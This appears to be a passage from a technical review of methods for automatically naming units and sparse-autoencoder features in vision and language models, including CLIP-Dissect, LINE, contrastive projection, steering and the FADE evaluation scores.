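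Colours were the most common kind of name in the first layer of all four networks and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants outnumbered them later. This progression therefore doesn't depend on training with labels. Many units in the early layers shared a name. For example, 19 units in the first layer of the network trained on labels were called "green". The early layers had fewer than 100 different names, and the number roughly doubled in later layers. The masked autoencoder had unusually many units named for textures, which made up almost half of the named units in its middle layers.

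Dorszewski and colleagues discarded every name that scored below the average for its layer. This left between 309 and 331 named units per layer, depending on the network, and 57% to 60% of units without a name. The cut-off largely determined this share, because even a layer in which every unit had an excellent name would have lost about half of its names.

With a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would have kept more names than the other models, since its average score was 0.21 and theirs were all about 0.17. This is surprising because, in the 2026 experiments, people found DINOv2's features the hardest to locate, although they felt most confident about them. A high score means only that CLIP matches a word closely to the photographs that activate a feature most strongly, and that word may be as misleading as people's confidence was.

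Some of the names look like by-products of CLIP's training. Only 1,450 of the 20,000 words named a unit, and "fujifilm" and "slashdot" were among them. Probably none of these networks has a unit for a brand of camera. The name "fujifilm" more likely appears because CLIP learned from captions that mentioned the camera.

### Finding the nearest word

A sparse autoencoder feature can get its name without any photographs, provided that it comes from CLIP itself. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the numbers that CLIP's image network produces. Each feature c has a vector p_c, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction, in proportion to the feature's activation, whenever the feature is active. If T(v) stands for CLIP's numbers for the word v, the feature's name is

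$$s_c = \arg\max_v \, \cos\big(p_c,\, T(v)\big)$$

or in words, the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the feature's.

Comparing a feature's vector with a word's vector works in CLIP because its training placed images and captions in one space. DINOv3's features also have vectors, but it was trained without text, so words have no position in its space. Even if CLIP's vectors had the same number of dimensions as DINOv3's, the similarity between a CLIP word vector and a DINOv3 feature vector would depend on the arbitrary order of the dimensions in each model.

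Even the word nearest to a feature can be far from it. Rao and colleagues asked people to rate features at different distances from their names. The closer the name, the more the feature's top photographs had in common, and some of the features furthest from any word seemed to have no consistent meaning. Overall, people rated the names as more accurate than those CLIP-Dissect gave to CLIP's raw units.

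A feature's name also depends on which words are in the list. When Rao and colleagues deleted "bridge" from the list, two features that had both been named "bridge" became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" instead, the features got those names. Anyone who saw only the name "prague" would conclude that CLIP had a feature for a city.

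Rao and colleagues also tested whether the names could be used to control a classifier that took the named features as input. Its training photographs always showed land birds on land and water birds on water, while the test photographs mixed birds and backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% when they kept only the features with bird-related names, and fell to 60.8% when they removed those features. As a group, these features therefore carried information about birds, whether or not each name was right.

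### Proposing and revising names

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, used a language model to propose names beyond the fixed list. Their method starts with ten ImageNet class names: the five whose photographs activate the unit most, and five chosen at random. An image generator makes five pictures for each name, and the name's score is the unit's average activation for them. The language model receives the names with their scores and proposes another, which the method scores in the same way. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best names. The method then assigns the highest-scoring name to the unit.

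This is a form of activation maximisation that searches over descriptions instead of pixels. It needs no gradient, only the unit's activations.

For one unit in a network trained on scenes, the highest-scoring starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model's second proposal, "flat surface", scored only 0.11. Its third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and no later proposal came close. After that, the language model proposed only names related to gym equipment. The unit may respond to two unrelated things, and the final name covers only one of them.

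Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the method on 100 units of DINOv3, among other networks. They generated pictures from each unit's name. These pictures activated the unit more strongly than random photographs did 94% of the time for names from LINE and 76% of the time for names from CLIP-Dissect.

The test favours LINE because both use the same image generator, and LINE chooses names by how strongly the generated pictures activate the unit. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its result fell to 91%, so the shared generator explains only a small part of LINE's advantage.

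Another test used real photographs. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, scored how well each photograph fitted a unit's name, and the test measured the correlation between these scores and the unit's activations. For DINOv3, the average correlation was 0.032 for LINE and 0.009 for CLIP-Dissect. These values are low partly because most units respond to rare things. If a unit perfectly detected a class that makes up 0.1% of the photographs, and SigLIP scored that class five standard deviations above everything else, the correlation would still be only about 0.16. LINE's average of 0.032 is weak even compared with that figure.

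The best of the starting names reached 0.035. So for DINOv3, the language model's proposals made the names better at activating the units but no better at predicting how the units respond to photographs in general. Across all the networks, only about a quarter of the winning names came from the language model, and the rest were ImageNet classes.

### Similar pictures that leave the unit inactive

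A unit that responds to cardboard cartons could easily be misnamed "cat", because people like to photograph cats in cartons. More photographs of cats in cartons wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a photograph of a cat without a carton would if the unit stayed inactive.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, built this comparison into the naming method. They take the 30 photographs that activate a unit most and pair each one with the most similar photograph, according to CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. They then remove from the first photograph's vector what it shares with the second:

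$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\big\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \big\rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

Here φ gives CLIP's vector for a photograph, scaled to length 1. The photograph that activates the unit is x⁺, its partner is x⁻, and γ sets how much to remove. The unit's name is the word closest to the average of these vectors, weighted by how strongly each photograph activates the unit.

In a simplified space with one axis for "spider" and one for "web", a photograph of a spider in its web might have the vector (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to "spider". Its partner, which shows a spider on a leaf, has the vector (1, 0). The similarity between the two is 0.8, so with γ = 1 the subtraction gives (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), and the nearest word is now "web". One unit that Bouanani and colleagues studied behaved like this. Other methods gave the name "spider" or "garden spider", while theirs gave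 "spider web", and pictures generated from "spider web" activated the unit far more than pictures generated from the other names.

The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the partner photographs showed other animals in the same surroundings. Subtracting them removed most of the information about animals from the vector, and the method named the feature "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it named the feature "african elephant".

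Pictures generated from the new names activated units to an average of 43.3% of their highest activation for any photograph, compared with 40.8% for names from CLIP-Dissect, across four sets of units and three word lists. The gain is small but statistically clear. On real photographs, the best names came from another method, which fits a unit's whole range of activations. The contrast seems to help most in finding what activates a unit strongly.

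Bouanani and colleagues also gave both groups of photographs to a model that can describe images, and asked what the first group had that the second lacked. For 200 features with three names each, this produced 529 different names on average, compared with 390 when the model received only the first group. The names also matched the features' activations better for all but one of the models they tried.

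### Switching a feature on for a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoided the problem of misleading surroundings by using a picture with no content. They studied image networks that feed into a language model, such as the one in Google's Gemma 3. They gave the network a plain white image and, in a middle layer, added the feature's vector at every position:

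$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \alpha\, d$$

Here z_j holds the activations at position j, d is the feature's vector and α sets the strength. The language model was then asked to describe the image, and its answer became the feature's name.

One feature's top photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With the white image, the language model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The feature seems to respond to the branches, although the bird is the obvious subject of every photograph.

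To see how common this mistake was, Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the white image had the largest advantage in marking the active area. Naming from top photographs, with the active area shown by a heatmap, mislabelled a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. When they instead hid everything outside the active area, the number fell to 23, so much of the problem has a simpler remedy than steering. These 300 features weren't a random sample, so the mistake must be less common overall.

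The white image alone gave worse names on most measures. They tested the names with generated pictures, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did. In Gemma 3, a generated picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did 67.5% of the time for names from the white image and 79.1% for names from top photographs with heatmaps. Combining the two methods, by adding the feature's vector while the language model received the top photographs, raised this to 83.8%. Random directions did much worse than real features, so the descriptions depend at least partly on the features themselves. The descriptions also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

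The method requires a language model that has learned to interpret the image network's activations. Gemma includes one, but DINOv3 does not. Activating the same feature everywhere in a white image also puts the network in a highly artificial state, much as a synthetic image does when it drives a unit far above its normal range. The description reflects how the feature affects the language model's answer, which may differ from what activates the feature.

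### Units in language models

The difference between what activates a feature and what the feature causes is easier to study in language models, where both are text. But activation maximisation is awkward to apply to these models because their input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own vector. Gradient ascent would slightly change the vector for "cat", for example, and the new vector would not correspond to any token.

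The gradient can still suggest which word to swap in. If e_old and e_new are the vectors of the current token and a possible replacement, the unit's activation a changes by roughly

$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial e_{\text{old}}}$$

This estimate is unreliable because replacing a word is a large step. The search therefore tests many promising replacements and keeps those that raise the activation. This search alone tends to produce gibberish. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) also favours text that the model assigns a high probability, which serves the same purpose as an image prior.

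Most researchers use existing text. One pass through a large collection gives the top-activating examples for every unit, while a search has to run separately for each unit. The examples are readable, and another language model can summarise them, which makes it practical to describe millions of features. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 in this way to describe the units of GPT-2, and their approach became the usual one.

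A collection of existing text can lack the inputs that would activate a feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,850 sparse autoencoder features of the model Gemma 2 that had seemed dead because no text in the usual collection activated them. They wrote new inputs based on the words that each feature makes more or less likely. These inputs activated 62% of the features in the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those in its other layers. Most of the successful inputs were a start marker followed by a single token.

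The main finding is that the usual descriptions of features are incomplete. One feature was active on text about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the inputs and the outputs of a feature. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For units in a version of Llama 3.1, descriptions based on top-activating text passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for descriptions based on the words a unit promotes.

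To test descriptions against the model's output, they had the model write text with the feature amplified, and with each of two random features amplified. A second language model then had to pick the text that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by chance. Descriptions of features in Gemma 2's residual stream led to the right choice 49.2% of the time when based on top-activating text and 56.5% when based on promoted words. Descriptions that used both kinds of information usually did best on both tests. A name based only on top-activating examples is therefore a better guide to when a feature is active than to what it does.

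### How a plausible name fails

Researchers usually score a description by having a language model predict the feature's activations from it and comparing the predictions with the real activations. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that this can hide serious problems and proposed four separate scores.

- Clarity is high if new text written to fit the description activates the feature more than ordinary text does.
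- Responsiveness is high if existing text that fits the description activates the feature more than text that doesn't.
- Purity is high if nearly all the text that strongly activates the feature fits the description.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the thing described.

The clarity score is |2A − 1|, where A is the probability that a new text has a higher activation than an ordinary one. If A is 0.9, clarity is 0.8, and if A is 0.5, as it would be for an irrelevant description, clarity is 0. The faithfulness score compares the text the model produces when the feature is switched off with the text it produces when the feature is at its most effective setting. If 10% of the texts mention the subject with the feature off and 40% do at the best setting, faithfulness is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.33.

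One feature was active for the expression "under someone's belt" but was described only as "belt". The description scored well for responsiveness and purity because "belt" appears in the text that activates the feature, and anyone who checked it against the top-activating examples would have accepted it. Its clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts produces sentences about clothing.

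Another feature responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its purity. Puri and colleagues found that the usual score often misses this kind of failure. Among features of Llama 3.1, the 10% whose activations were predicted most accurately scored only slightly above average for clarity and responsiveness, and below average for purity. Puri and colleagues' own scores also depend on a language model's judgement of what each text is about, so they can't detect a mistake that this model shares with the one that wrote the description.

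### From labels to captions

A program can now name a unit after a class without anyone first labelling examples of that class. Users can add a concept to CLIP-Dissect by typing a word, instead of marking it in many photographs as Broden required. For everyday photographs this saves real effort, and it makes it possible to name units that match nothing in any labelled collection, in networks like DINOv3.

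But CLIP learned what the words mean from captions that people wrote. LINE's image generator and the language model attached to Gemma's image network also depend on pictures paired with text. LINE even picks its first names using 50 labelled photographs from each ImageNet class. Lao's argument that human choices enter unlabelled training applies just as well to naming.

Captions also tend to omit objects that pixel labels include. Someone labelling the pixels of a photograph has to mark the carton as well as the cat, but someone captioning it will probably mention only the cat. A model trained on captions may therefore be biased towards the things people like to write about, and the mistakes with cartons, webs and branches are all consistent with this.

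The dependence on captions is most obvious in fields where captions are scarce. For a network trained on photographs of skin, Bouanani and colleagues needed versions of CLIP adapted to dermatology. The image-describing models from their other experiments mostly gave generic, non-medical names, so they switched to GPT-5.2. They also had no suitable image generator to test the results. Oikarinen and Weng likewise warn that their method may fail on astronomical images.

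Checking the names with SigLIP or the image generators raises the same difficulty, because they also learned from captioned pictures and may share CLIP's mistakes. Their agreement with CLIP is therefore weaker evidence than a person's would be. If CLIP-Dissect calls a unit in DINOv3 "spider", a better test would be to measure the unit's activations for twenty photographs of spiders without webs and twenty of webs without spiders. A person could sort those forty photographs in a few minutes, and the result wouldn't depend on captions.
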